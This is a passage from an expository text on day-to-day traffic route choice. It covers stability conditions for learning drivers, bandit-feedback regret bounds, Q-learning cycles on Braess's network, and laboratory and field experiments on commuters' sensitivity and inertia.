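On the example network L is 20 minutes, so the second condition allows a learning rate of up to 0.025 per minute, or a = 1, while the true limit is a = 8. The theorem's limit is lower because it has to hold for every network. The theorem also applies to some networks where roads delay each other unequally, if the asymmetry is mild. For the circle of three roads that give way to one another, it applies when s is below about 8.8, although travel times remain monotone up to s = 24.

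Averaging can produce the same choices as adding up, but only if w and drivers' sensitivity change in step. This happens if drivers give all past days equal weight, so that w is 1/n after n days, and their sensitivity grows in proportion to n. Li and colleagues could find no plausible reason why anyone would behave like this. They also tested n^0.99 or n^1.01 in place of n in one or both formulas on a small network. The exact version reached their target precision, a relative gap of one billionth, within a month, while none of the altered versions reached it in 100,000 days. They do not know why. A likely reason is that the mismatch works like a small memory loss, or its opposite, which by then is about one millionth a day and still keeps traffic slightly off equilibrium. The target is so precise that no driver on a real road would notice the difference.

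A bigger weakness of the cumulative model is that its drivers never forget. Suppose the third road in the example has been a quarter of a minute slower for 1,000 days, and engineers then improve it until it is three quarters of a minute faster than the others. Its accumulated disadvantage is about 250 minutes, so more than 300 days pass before even 1% of drivers use it. If drivers forgot 1% of their totals each day, the disadvantage could never grow much beyond 25 minutes, and the road would reach 1% of traffic in about ten days. The first two roads would stay within about two seconds of each other, so this small amount of forgetting seems worthwhile.

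### Settled traffic still fluctuates

All these models treat drivers as a continuum, so choice probabilities become exact shares of traffic. Cascetta (1989), in *A stochastic process approach to the analysis of temporal dynamics*, started instead from the premise that no transport system stays in the same state from day to day, because demand, choices and travel times all vary. On this view, a model should predict a probability distribution of traffic, which an equilibrium can at best summarize.

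The simplest source of variation is the number of drivers. If N drivers each choose a road with probability ½, the share on road 1 has a standard deviation of ½/√N, or half a percentage point for 10,000 drivers. When drivers on the example network respond to yesterday's times, a chance excess on one road causes a shortage the next day, and the fluctuations grow to

½ / √(N(1 − (10θ)²)).

For 10,000 drivers this is 0.6 percentage points at θ = 0.05 and 1.1 at θ = 0.09. Both values of θ are below the stability limit of 0.1, but the daily split keeps changing. Close to the limit, when road 1 is unusually full one day, it tends to be unusually empty the next, much as in a two-day cycle. A few weeks of traffic counts may not be enough to tell a nearly unstable system from one that cycles.

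Cascetta gave conditions under which the distribution of traffic converges to the same long-run distribution from any start. Watling (1998), in *Moment approximation to a markov model of binary route choice*, says it is sufficient that drivers remember a limited number of days and that each driver always has some chance of choosing each road. Any split can then follow from any history, so the starting point eventually no longer affects the distribution.

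This theorem has no condition on θ, so traffic can have a unique long-run distribution and still cycle permanently. Suppose 100 drivers on the example network use yesterday's times with θ = 0.2. Without chance variation, traffic would alternate between 98/2 and 2/98. The long-run distribution averages 50/50 but has a peak near each extreme and almost no probability at the even split. The road that is full on odd days would change only if about half the drivers made an unlikely choice on the same morning, which would practically never happen.

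When the resting point is stable, large populations behave more simply. Wu and colleagues prove that on any given day the shares approach those of the running-average model as the number of commuters grows. Watling and Cantarella (2013), in *Modelling sources of variation in transportation systems*, describe a related long-run result by Gary Davis and Nancy Nihan. If the number of drivers and road capacity grow together, the distribution of traffic approaches a normal distribution centred on the stochastic user equilibrium.

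In small populations the average can differ from that equilibrium. If travel time rises ever more steeply with traffic, busy days add more delay than quiet days save, so a road's average time is longer than its time at average traffic. The difference is about half the second derivative of the travel-time function multiplied by the variance of the traffic. On the roads with 17 minutes of driving and a fourth-power delay, 100 drivers who choose by coin toss lose about 11 seconds a trip this way. In an example by Watling with 200 vehicles an hour, route 1 carries 76.5 of them at the Wardrop equilibrium and 82.6 at the stochastic user equilibrium. The average flow in his approximation approaches 82.6 as the number of drivers grows.

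So far, each driver's noise has been independent of the others'. This noise spreads drivers' choices, but its effects on the split largely cancel when there are many drivers. An accident, a storm or a wrong estimate in a popular app changes what everyone sees, so its effect on the split does not shrink as the number of drivers grows.

Suppose an accident makes road 1 of the example network 20 minutes slower than road 2 for one day. If all drivers respond to yesterday's times with θ = 0.05, the share on road 1 over the next four days is 27%, 61%, 44% and 53%. If they use a running average with w = 0.2, the share falls only to 45% and returns gradually. Now suppose instead that small shocks with a standard deviation of 4 minutes affect the time gap every day. If drivers use only yesterday's times, the split varies with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, ten times the variation caused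 by the private noise of 10,000 drivers. With the running average, this falls to about 1.4 points. Averaging helps even though traffic was stable without it, because drivers react less to any one unusual day.

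## Learning from one's own trips

A commuter who takes road 1 learns how long it took today, but she doesn't learn about road 2 unless an app or a colleague tells her. Most of the drivers discussed so far had full feedback, meaning they learned the travel time on every road. Under bandit feedback, a driver learns only the travel time on the route she took. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine she plays. The driver also doesn't know how travel times depend on traffic or how the other drivers choose.

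### What small regret guarantees

A driver can keep her regret small without knowing any of this. Regret is the difference between her average travel time and that of the best single route in hindsight. Some learning rules bring it to zero in the long run whatever causes the delays, and a few of them need only bandit feedback. On the example network, where every trip takes between 10 and 30 minutes, multiplicative weights with full feedback and a well-chosen learning rate guarantees an average regret of at most 11.8/√T minutes after T days. This bound falls to one minute after 139 days and a tenth of a minute after 38 years. It covers the worst case, including traffic designed to mislead her, so a real driver would usually do better.

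Blum and colleagues proved that vanishing regret puts a continuum of drivers near equilibrium on most days. A day counts as near equilibrium if the average trip takes at most slightly longer than the fastest route that day. When average regret has fallen to ε, both the extra time allowed and the share of days that exceed it are at most proportional to the fourth root of ε. The constant of proportionality grows with the number of roads and the steepness of the travel times. Halving the bound on the share of days not near equilibrium requires regret to fall sixteenfold, which takes 256 times as many days if regret falls like 1/√T. On the example network, the link between regret and distance from equilibrium is much tighter.

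The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular day. Suppose traffic on the example network splits evenly except on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when all drivers take the same road, alternating between the two. This happens 31 times in the first 1,000 days. Average regret still falls roughly like 10/√T minutes, so the drivers satisfy the theorem's assumption, but every trip takes 30 minutes on day 10,000. Still, on most days, a driver who follows a vanishing-regret rule has an expected travel time close to that of the fastest route.

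The guarantee can also fail when travel times rise very steeply with traffic. In an example by Blum and colleagues, road 1 has no delay until it carries a third of the drivers, and road 2 has none until it carries two thirds. Beyond those points the delay jumps to 1. Only a split of exactly 1/3 to 2/3 avoids all delay. Under any other split, one road has a delay of 1 and carries at least a third of the drivers, while the other has no delay. If each road is the slow one on half the days, neither is the better choice in hindsight and nobody has much regret, but traffic is never close to equilibrium.

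The theorem also needs a continuum of drivers. Suppose two drivers share two roads, each road takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and the drivers repeat this four-day pattern:

| Day | Driver A | Driver B | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | road 1 | road 1 | 2 min |
| 2 | road 2 | road 2 | 2 min |
| 3 | road 1 | road 2 | 1 min |
| 4 | road 2 | road 1 | 1 min |

Drivers A and B both average 1.5 minutes. Each would also have averaged 1.5 minutes by always taking road 1 or always taking road 2, so neither has any regret. But on half the days, either could have halved her trip time by switching roads while the other stayed put. A driver who makes up a noticeable share of the traffic slows any road she joins, so fixed routes look worse in hindsight. This effect shrinks as the number of drivers grows. With 100 drivers on the example network, it is 0.1 minutes, so the split can still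 vary by about five percentage points with zero regret, as much as if every driver chose by tossing a coin.

### Estimating the roads one didn't take

To keep her regret small under bandit feedback, a driver needs to estimate travel times on the roads she didn't take. The standard method is to divide the travel time she observes by the probability with which she chose that road, and to record zero for every other road. If she takes road 2 with probability 10% and it takes 25 minutes, she records 250 minutes for it on about one day in ten and zero on the others. These estimates average 25 minutes, which is correct, but their standard deviation is 75 minutes. She therefore has to adjust her probabilities only slightly after each trip and keep every road's probability from getting too small.

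The number of routes on a network is a second difficulty. If any ten of 40 roads make up a route, there are about 850 million routes, too many for a driver to try. In *Taming the Exponential Action Set*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023) let drivers estimate the travel time on each road separately and add up the estimates. This requires slightly more information than bandit feedback, because a driver has to know how long she spent on each road of her trip. Her total regret after T days is at most proportional to kF√T, where F is the number of roads and k is the number in a route. In the example, kF is 400. For a standard rule that treats every route as a separate option, the factor in place of kF is the square root of the number of routes, about 29,000.

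This bound holds for each driver individually, but with finitely many drivers it doesn't guarantee that they reach equilibrium. Dong and colleagues also prove fast convergence to a strict equilibrium, where any driver who switched routes alone would lose time. The even split of 100 drivers on the example network is one such equilibrium. But their proof assumes that drivers get full feedback and start close to the equilibrium.

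Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, give a rule that achieves both aims from any start, even though each driver sees only the total time of her own trip. She shifts her probabilities in small steps towards routes that seem faster. She also keeps a minimum probability on each of a small set of routes, from which she can work out the time of every other route. This minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/5), so it halves when the number of days grows 32-fold.

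The drawback is that the rule can be slow to learn. Total regret can grow like T^(4/5), so halving the average regret takes up to 32 times as many days, compared with four times for a rule whose regret grows like √T. If all drivers use the rule, the largest saving available to any of them, averaged over days, falls below ε after a number of days proportional to 1/ε⁵. An earlier rule from 2023 had the same dependence on ε but needed the time on each road of the trip. Both results are worst-case bounds and show only that the time is polynomial. The bound of Dadi and colleagues grows with roughly the thirteenth power of the number of drivers, which is a factor of ten trillion for ten drivers.

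### A simpler rule

Few commuters would divide their travel times by probabilities. Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010), in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*, study drivers who do something more natural. Each driver remembers an estimate of the travel time on every route and makes a logit choice based on these estimates. After the trip, she updates the estimate for the route she took:

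new estimate = (1 − γ) × old estimate + γ × today's travel time.

She does not change her estimates for the other routes. The weight γ shrinks from day to day, for example as 1/n on day n. The rule resembles the running average of the previous section, but each driver now has her own record, and its entries for routes she rarely takes are old.

Every day's outcome is random, because each driver's choice is. To see where the process leads, consider day 1,000, when a new trip has a weight of 0.1%. Over the next ten days the estimates hardly change, so the choice probabilities hardly change either, while the actual choices vary by chance. The ten small updates add up to nearly their expected total. In the long run the estimates therefore follow a smooth path. If x is a driver's estimate for a route, p is the probability that she takes it, and C is the time she can expect on it given how the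 others choose, then

dx/dt = p (C − x).

Each estimate moves towards the true expected time at a speed proportional to how often the driver takes that route. If she takes a route one day in twenty, she corrects her estimate of it at a twentieth of the full speed. Under logit choice she takes every route with positive probability, so she eventually corrects every estimate. One unit of t spans the days whose weights add up to 1. With weights of 1/n, the path from day 10 to day 20 is therefore about as long, measured in t, as the path from day 1,000 to day 2,000.

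At a resting point of this path, all estimates are correct and the drivers' noisy choices produce exactly the times they expect. This is the stochastic user equilibrium for a finite number of drivers, so it generally differs from the Wardrop equilibrium, as other logit models do. Cominetti and colleagues prove that the process converges to a unique resting point with probability one if

ωδ < 2,

where δ is the longest delay that one extra driver can add to a road, and ω is the sum of the sensitivities of all the other drivers (the largest such sum, if drivers differ). With 100 equally sensitive drivers on the example network, δ is 0.2 minutes, and the condition requires a sensitivity below about 0.1 per minute, the same limit as for drivers who choose by yesterday's times alone.

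This limit probably comes from the method of proof, not from the drivers' behaviour. If all drivers are equally sensitive, there is only one resting point as long as the sensitivity times δ is below 2. For 100 drivers on the example network, that allows a sensitivity of up to 10 per minute, a hundred times the limit. Cominetti and colleagues proved only that traffic returns to this point from nearby, but in their extensive simulations it did so from every starting point. This agrees with the running-average model, where a small enough weight on the newest day stabilises traffic at any sensitivity.

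### Two drivers, two roads

Beyond the limit, drivers can learn to avoid each other. Dumett and Cominetti (2018), in *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games*, work this out completely for two drivers and two roads. A resting point is stable if

β₁β₂ δ² p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) < 1,

where β₁ and β₂ are the sensitivities, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of taking road 1, and δ is now the delay one driver causes the other, added up over both roads. The probabilities can make the left side at most β₁β₂δ²/16, so every resting point is stable if β₁β₂δ² is below 16.

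If the example network has only two drivers, each needs 20 minutes alone on a road and 30 if they share it, so δ is 20. When both have a sensitivity of 0.1 per minute, the only resting point is for each to choose either road with equal probability, and their trips average 25 minutes. This point becomes unstable when the sensitivity passes 0.2, and two new stable points appear. In each of these, at a sensitivity of 0.3, one driver takes road 1 on 93% of days and the other takes road 2 on 93% of days, and the average trip falls to 21.3 minutes. Which driver ends up mostly on which road depends on chance in their early trips.

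Whether the two drivers keep tossing a coin or separate depends only on the product of their sensitivities. If one has a sensitivity of 0.8 and the other 0.04, the product is 0.032, which is below the limit of 0.04, so they don't separate. In the last section, all the drivers saw the same travel times, so high sensitivity made them move together. Here each driver learns from her own trips, and high sensitivity lets her settle into a habit that suits the other's.

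Dumett and Cominetti prove that there are always one, two or three resting points. Two occur only in borderline cases, when a stable and an unstable point are about to merge and disappear. When there are three, the middle one is unstable. Very sensitive drivers take different roads only if driving alone on the slower road is quicker than sharing the faster one. If road 2 took a lone driver 35 minutes and sharing road 1 took 30, both drivers would take road 1. In every case, the smooth path leads to a resting point from almost every start, so it has no stable cycles.

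### Random travel times and shrinking steps

When drivers react weakly, accidents and bad weather disturb the split less, but a real imbalance takes longer to correct. Suppose drivers on the example network follow the linear rule, in which a share k of all drivers switches routes for each minute of difference in travel time, and random shocks with a standard deviation of 4 minutes affect that difference every day.

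| Share k that switches per minute | Random variation of the split (standard deviation) | Days to remove nine tenths of an imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10 points | 1 |
| 0.5% | 3.3 points | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 points | 56 |

The first value of k is the ideal one without shocks, but with shocks it produces the largest swings in the table.

Shrinking steps avoid this trade-off if the roads don't change. Suppose k is 2.5%/n on day n. The deviation from an even split after n days is then the average of all n shocks, divided by −40. Good and bad days cancel out, so the standard deviation is 10/√n percentage points, or one point after 100 days. To keep the total effect of chance bounded, Cominetti and colleagues require the squares of their weights to have a finite sum, in addition to Horowitz's condition that the weights add up to infinity. Weights of 1/n satisfy both conditions.

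A driver or navigation service that doesn't know how random the roads are can't choose the best step sizes in advance. In *Fast Routing under Uncertainty*, Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos study this problem for a navigation platform that splits traffic among routes, sees the resulting time on every road and then revises the split. They measure its progress by how far the potential, averaged over the random conditions, is above its lowest value. With a step size of 1/√n on day n, ordinary multiplicative weights shrinks this gap at a rate of about 1/√T after T days, though the guarantee applies to the average split over all days, not the current one. On a network without randomness, an accelerated version with momentum reaches 1/T². To make the guaranteed gap 100 times smaller, the first method needs 10,000 times as many days and the second needs ten times as many. But when travel times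 are random, the accelerated version fails to converge because the shocks keep disturbing its momentum.

AdaWeight, a method from 2021, converges to equilibrium at a rate of 1/T² on static networks and 1/√T on random ones, where T is the number of rounds. It does not need to be told which kind of network it is running on. In each round it obtains travel times for two splits, a test split and the one it recommends, and lowers its learning rate more when the two sets of times differ more. On a static network, the splits and their travel times grow more alike, so the learning rate levels off at a positive value. On a random network, the times keep differing and the learning rate keeps falling. The guarantee also covers the split that the platform actually recommends.

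In a simulation with 276 roads, 3,366 routes and random errors in the measured travel times, AdaWeight and ordinary multiplicative weights approached equilibrium, but the accelerated method did not. On a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, with 76 roads and no randomness, all three converged, and AdaWeight matched the accelerated method's convergence rate. These simulations give little evidence about individual commuters, who don't see every road. Even a platform can get travel times for the test split only by sending drivers on it or by relying on a model of the network.

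### Learning a hidden road condition

Drivers sometimes know of a possible problem on a road but not whether it has occurred. Suppose a storm may have damaged road 1 of the example network, which would add 25 minutes to every trip on it. Drivers at first think there is a 50% chance of damage. Each day they split so that both roads have the same expected travel time, and everyone then learns the average time on each road in use, which includes some random variation. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of damage by how much more likely the observed time is with damage than without it.

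If q is the probability drivers give to road 1 being damaged, the share who take it is (20 − 25q)/40, or about 19% on the first day. If the road is sound, the reports usually push q towards zero, and traffic settles at 50/50. If it is damaged, q rises until it reaches 80%, and then everyone takes road 2 and reports from road 1 stop. Drivers remain uncertain about the damage but have no reason to switch back.

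The same thing can happen when the road is sound. A few slow days on road 1 may push q above 80% by bad luck. Then nobody uses the road, no new reports come in to correct the mistake, and every trip takes 30 minutes instead of 20 from then on. While the road is sound, the odds of damage stay the same on average from one day to the next. If they start at 1, the probability that they ever reach 4, which corresponds to q = 80%, is therefore at most one in four.

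Manxi Wu, Saurabh Amin and Asuman Ozdaglar proved for a broad class of games that beliefs and choices settle with probability one when players learn like this. The final belief correctly predicts what players observe, given how they play, and their play is an equilibrium under that belief. The belief may still be wrong about anything they don't observe. Some of these errors do no immediate harm. Suppose drivers don't know whether road 1 takes 10 + 20x or 15 + 10x minutes. An even split gives 20 minutes in both cases, so they never find out which is true. If traffic doubled, though, an even split would take 30 minutes in one case and 25 in the other.

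The harmful error depends on drivers thinking only about their next trip. If q is 85%, trying the empty road adds 1.25 minutes to a driver's trip on average, but there is a 15% chance that the road is sound and would save her 20 minutes a day. The rules for bandit feedback include such trials, which is one reason they need a minimum probability of choosing routes that look bad.

### When bad information shortens the trip

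On the example network, cycles only lengthen the average trip. On Braess's network with the free link, however, trips take 2 hours at equilibrium, although 1½ hours is possible. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, found that simple learning programs with bandit feedback do better than this equilibrium by cycling.

Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 programs that use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps an estimate for each of the three routes and updates only the one it took, like the drivers in Cominetti and colleagues' model. Unlike those drivers, it gives the newest trip a constant weight α and takes the route with the best estimate, except that 1% of the time it picks a route at random. The researchers ran each simulation for 100,000 rounds and repeated every combination of settings 40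 times.

Travel times typically fell suddenly from near 2 hours and then rose slowly, over and over. The formulas for the routes suggest how this happens. If shares u and d of the programs take the two old routes and the rest take the new one, the old routes take 2 − d and 2 − u hours and the new one takes 2 − u − d. The new route is never slower than an old one, but a program that has left it keeps its old estimate until a random choice takes it there again, about once in 300 rounds. As programs return to the new route, every route gets slower. Eventually a program's estimate for the new route becomes worse than its old estimate for one of the others, and it leaves. When many programs leave together, some for each old route, both old routes get faster, which makes leaving look like the right choice.

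The length of the cycles depends on α. At 0.7, cycles are short, with a long climb and a sharp drop. At 0.01 they are long, and the programs spend much of the time near the 2-hour equilibrium. Average travel times are lowest for α between about 0.6 and 0.8. Carissimo and colleagues then let programs also update the routes they hadn't taken, with a separate weight β. As β rose towards α, travel times got longer. When β equalled α, so that programs learned about all routes equally fast, the cycles disappeared and the programs ended up at the 2-hour equilibrium.

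These results don't contradict the theorem of Blum and colleagues, because the programs' regret doesn't vanish. If 10% of programs take each old route, the average trip is 109 minutes instead of 120, but each program on an old route could save six minutes by switching alone. Averaged over all programs, the regret is 1.2 minutes. On this network, the average saving over a 2-hour trip can't exceed √(2 × regret), with both in hours, so any group of learners whose regret goes to zero will return to 2-hour trips.

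The designer of a single program therefore has a reason to depart from what is best for the group. Carissimo and colleagues tested this by changing one program's α while the other 99 kept a common value. When the others used a value between 0.1 and 1, the single program did best with about 0.01, because a long average filters out the noise that the others create. When the others used less than 0.05, it did best with a high value such as 0.5, which let it follow their slow cycles. The rate of random choices showed the same pattern. No common setting was stable, so self-interested designers would end up with different settings and, according to Carissimo and colleagues, little or none of the gain. A program with access to travel times on the other routes always gained by using them.

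Carissimo and colleagues suggest that an operator who sets the learning rates for a whole fleet of automated vehicles could keep the gain, and that a traffic authority without that control might limit how fast drivers get information about other routes. This advice applies only to networks where, as in Braess's network, the equilibrium isn't the best possible split of traffic.

Differences in learning speed also affect who benefits from a new route. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, model commuters as Q-learners with unequal learning rates, assuming that people with more money, time or information adapt faster. One of their networks is a simplified Amsterdam metro with 100 commuters from the west and 100 from the east. At equilibrium, the North–South line cuts total travel time by 24% and halves the gap between the two groups'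 average trips. A planned western connection cuts travel time by another 10% and reduces the gap to a sixth of its original size. In the simulations with learning, however, an expansion could shorten travel overall and still widen the gap, because the faster learners took up the new routes before the others did.

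## What people and roads do

Theory gives the conditions under which traffic settles, but not how strongly people react, how much they remember or how often they reconsider. Researchers have studied this in laboratory games, where a group repeatedly chooses roads on a screen for money, and in records of real traffic. In the laboratory, traffic keeps fluctuating around equilibrium, but the fluctuations look more like chance than like the cycles in the models. Traffic on real roads fluctuates less than in the laboratory.

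### Two hundred commutes in ninety minutes

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 minutes plus 2 for every driver on it, and the side road took 12 minutes plus 3 for every driver. Traffic is in equilibrium when twelve drivers take the main road and six take the side road, since both roads then take 30 minutes. In each round a student earned 40 points minus her travel time. The students did not know the formulas, only that the main road was faster if both roads carried the same number of drivers. Students in six groups saw only the time on the road they had chosen, and students in the other six saw the times on both roads.

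On average the groups were almost exactly at equilibrium, with 5.98 drivers on the side road under bandit feedback and 6.06 under full feedback. But no group settled there. The number of drivers on the side road had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9, depending on the session, and was still varying in the last rounds. Four or five of the 18 students changed roads in a typical round.

These fluctuations are much smaller than a synchronized cycle would produce. If all 18 students had switched together every round, the standard deviation would have been 9. If each student had taken the main road with a probability of 68% each round, regardless of what happened before, it would have been 1.98. Choosing this way is also an equilibrium, since no student could gain by choosing differently. Selten and colleagues reject it as an explanation because every group had a standard deviation below 1.98 and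 because it predicts 72% more road changes than they observed. The fluctuations made the average trip less than a minute longer than at equilibrium.

Students who saw both times changed roads slightly less often (4.3 changes per round instead of 4.8), and their traffic fluctuated slightly less. They did not need to take a road to learn its travel time. In every session, students who switched more often earned less. One reason is that a driver who leaves an equilibrium slows the road she joins. If she alone switches, her trip takes 33 minutes on the side road or 32 on the main road. But bad trips also prompt people to switch, so the correlation does not prove that switching caused the low earnings.

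*Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (Qi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger series of experiments with 312 students in China. Groups of 16 or 24 played for 75 to 110 rounds on eight networks and saw the travel times on all routes. Average traffic was again close to equilibrium, but traffic kept fluctuating from round to round.

In three pairs of these networks, one network has exactly twice the travel times of the other, so comparing them tests the overshooting theory. Both networks in a pair have the same equilibrium split, but any imbalance produces twice the time difference in the slower one. If drivers react with fixed strength to each minute of difference, they should be closer to overshooting there. The table shows the standard deviation of the number of drivers on road 1, in groups of 16.

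| Equilibrium split | Original times | Doubled times | Independent random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 / 5 | 1.71 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| 10.8 / 5.2 | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| 8 / 5 / 3 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Traffic fluctuated slightly less in all three pairs when travel times were doubled. We would expect this if drivers correct only part of each chance imbalance. When some drivers reconsider each day and lean towards the faster road, traffic varies less than it would under random choice, and a stronger reaction reduces the variation further until drivers begin to overshoot. But the differences are small, and each network had only three to five groups. Students with a fixed preference for one road would also lower the variation.

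Qi and colleagues describe their data with a logit model to which they add inertia and route-specific preferences. They prove that this process converges to a single equilibrium. The model reproduces the average traffic and the rates of switching between routes, but they leave the persistent fluctuations to later work.

Traffic was also volatile when people had less information. In Meneguzzer and Olivieri's *Day-to-day traffic dynamics* (2013), thirty people chose among three routes for 50 rounds and saw only the travel time on the route they had taken. The group occasionally reached equilibrium but never stayed there. Meneguzzer and Olivieri found trends suggesting that it might have come closer to equilibrium in a longer experiment. But the groups studied by Selten and colleagues did not settle in four times as many rounds on a simpler network.

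### One choice a day

Students who make 200 choices in an hour and a half have little time to form habits. Ye, Xiao and Yang (2018), in *Exploration of day-to-day route choice models by a virtual experiment*, ran their game over 26 days. Each morning 268 participants received the previous day's travel times on their phones and had until 9 p.m. to choose one of three routes. The network had the same layout as Braess's, with delays that rose as the fourth power of traffic. At equilibrium, each route carries about 89 people and takes 142 minutes. Only the people on the fastest route won money, about one yuan each on average.

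The swings were large at first and became smaller. Ye and colleagues ended the experiment on day 26 because traffic was then close to equilibrium. Stopping then may make the result look more settled than it was, since a group that keeps fluctuating also passes near equilibrium from time to time.

They fitted five adjustment rules, including Smith's, all of which have the Wardrop equilibrium as a resting point. When they used each rule to generate all 26 days with a single sensitivity, none reproduced the fluctuations. The rules did better at predicting one day ahead. The best three, including Smith's, were within ten people of the actual number on a route about 70% of the time and within twenty about 93% of the time.

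Under another of the best three rules, the net number of people who move from one route to another is proportional to the difference in travel time. Ye and colleagues estimated 0.075 people per minute of difference. With the travel times in their experiment, small swings would grow only if this number were above about 0.15. At half that limit, the estimated rate would bring traffic close to equilibrium within a few days.

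This estimate would be of similar size if participants had ignored travel times and picked a route at random every day, so it is weaker evidence that they responded to travel times than it appears. A route that was crowded by chance would lose more people than it gained the next day, because the same fraction of users would switch from any route to any other. Crowded routes are also slow, so people would seem to be moving away from slow routes.

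The same problem affects a test of an assumption behind many adjustment models, that drivers' new choices would have saved time in total at the previous day's travel times. Ye and colleagues consider the assumption well satisfied. It held on 17 of 25 days, but random choice would satisfy it on about 21. The early swings shrank, which is better evidence of learning because random choice would have produced equally large swings throughout.

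Ye and colleagues also checked whether people became less sensitive over time, as they would if their learning rate shrank. Sensitivity estimated over a moving 15-day window tended to fall, but the trend was statistically significant for only one of the original five rules, whose errors were correlated from day to day. They found little sign that people used travel times older than the previous day's, perhaps because their phones showed only the latest ones.

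Finally, Ye and colleagues calculated four Lyapunov functions, which theorists use to prove convergence. These were the potential, Smith's sum of squared savings, and two measures of distance from equilibrium. All four tended towards zero but jumped on day 9, when many people moved to the same route for no reason the researchers could identify. The proofs that these functions fall steadily assume continuous adjustment, so the jumps don't contradict them. But the jumps show that a month of daily choices can include large moves away from equilibrium.

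### Expecting the others to switch

After a slow trip, most people become more likely to try the other road. Others stay because they expect everyone else to leave. Selten and colleagues call these the direct and the contrary response. For each student, they counted road changes after rounds that paid less than the equilibrium payoff and after rounds that paid more, and combined the counts into a coefficient between −1 and 1. A student who switched after 30 of 80 low-paying rounds and 10 of 80 high-paying ones scores about 0.6. They found that 44% of students scored above 0.5 (direct), 14% scored below −0.5 (contrary) and 42% fell in between.

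The two types need not reflect different personalities. Selten and colleagues simulated 18 identical players who chose among four strategies: always take the main road, always take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily. Players became more likely to use a strategy as it earned them points. Luck in the early rounds led them into different habits, and the simulations matched the experiments on six measures, including the size of the fluctuations. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers searched 12,100 combinations of starting values and found only one that fitted all six measures.

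In another two-road experiment, reported in *Contrarians do better*, Meneguzzer (2019) again found that direct responses were more common, but contrarians had shorter trips on average. This would happen if the group tended to overcorrect, so that the slow road in one round was often the fast one in the next.

Contrarians can also make traffic more stable, because they cancel out some of the direct responses. Meneguzzer (2023), in *Modeling the Combined Effect of Travelers' Contrarian Behavior, Learning and Inertia*, adds them to a model with logit choice, a running average and drivers who reconsider only on some days. Direct drivers lean towards the road they expect to be faster, and contrarians lean equally strongly towards the other. Let h be the share of contrarians, w the weight of the newest day, q the share of drivers who reconsider and θ their sensitivity. On the example network, small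 disturbances of the even split die out if

10θ(1 − 2h) < (2/w − 1)(2/q − 1) and 10θ(2h − 1) < 1.

With no contrarians, the first condition is the stability limit for drivers with memory and habit. Each contrarian cancels the reaction of one direct driver, so the population reacts as if its sensitivity were θ(1 − 2h). If everyone reconsiders daily using yesterday's travel times and θ is 0.2, twice the usual limit, traffic settles when between 25% and 75% of drivers are contrarians.

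The second condition fails if too many drivers are contrarians. The slower road then attracts more drivers than it loses and becomes even more crowded. If 90% of drivers are contrarians and θ is 0.2, traffic settles with 86% of drivers on one road. That road takes 27 minutes and the other takes 13. When Ezaki and colleagues warned AI agents about switching, the agents ended up in a similar state. Memory and inertia relax the first condition but not the second.

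The mix of responses that Selten and colleagues found would help only to a limited extent on the example network. If 44% of drivers responded directly, 14% responded contrarily and the rest ignored travel times, the population would react 30% as strongly as if everyone responded directly. The limit on θ would rise from 0.1 to about 0.33 per minute. At that sensitivity, nearly 80% of direct responders would choose a road that had been four minutes faster.

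Contrarians assume that others will react to yesterday's times. A driver could go further and work out how many people will switch routes. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 driver expects yesterday's traffic to repeat, and a driver at any higher level expects everyone else to be exactly one level below her. In a variant called cognitive hierarchy theory, drivers at higher levels expect a mixture of all the lower levels. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Day-to-day Network Flow Dynamics* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) builds this variant into two adjustment models.

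Suppose that, under the linear rule on the example network, 6% of all drivers switch to the faster road for every minute of difference in travel time, which is enough to make the swings grow. A 60/40 split would then become 36/64 the next day. A level-1 driver foresees this and moves towards road 1, which she expects to be 5.6 minutes faster. If one driver in ten reasons this way and applies the same rule to predicted times, the next split is 42/58 instead, and the swings shrink by 18% a day. Traffic near the even split settles if between 7% and 42% of drivers are at level 1. Above 42%, their reactions to the predicted move outweigh the move itself, and traffic drifts away from the even split.

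Shen and colleagues find the same danger more generally. In both of their models, traffic can settle at several splits. One is the usual equilibrium, and the others appear when drivers anticipate each other too much. They derive conditions under which small disturbances of an equilibrium die out, but they could not determine where traffic ends up from every starting split. Their adjustment rule also fits the data of Ye and colleagues reasonably well, unlike the earlier rules. This supports the idea that people reason about others, although a model with additional parameters usually fits better anyway.

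### Estimating sensitivity and inertia

On real roads, nobody can set the travel times or ask each driver what she expects, so researchers have to infer her sensitivity and inertia from her choices. In the running-average model, they can estimate both from a single unusual day. If an accident makes road 1 ten minutes slower than drivers expect, the log odds of choosing it fall by θ × w × 10 the next day. If travel times then return to what drivers expected, the effect fades by a fraction w each day. The size of the drop gives θw, and the speed of the recovery gives w.

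Wu and colleagues prove that in principle three days of data are enough, if the time difference between two routes on the first day differs from what drivers expected. In practice, chance affects individual choices, so they calculate how likely the observed choices are for each combination of w, θ and the probability of staying at home. They then combine these likelihoods with prior assumptions to get a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit.

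If all drivers behave alike, daily counts of drivers on each route are as useful for estimating these parameters as a full record of who drove where, so a city could estimate them without tracking anyone. But counts are of little use for measuring differences between drivers. In a simulation where the true spread of learning weights was 0.5 on the researchers' scale, the estimates were 0.48 from individual records and 0.22 from counts.

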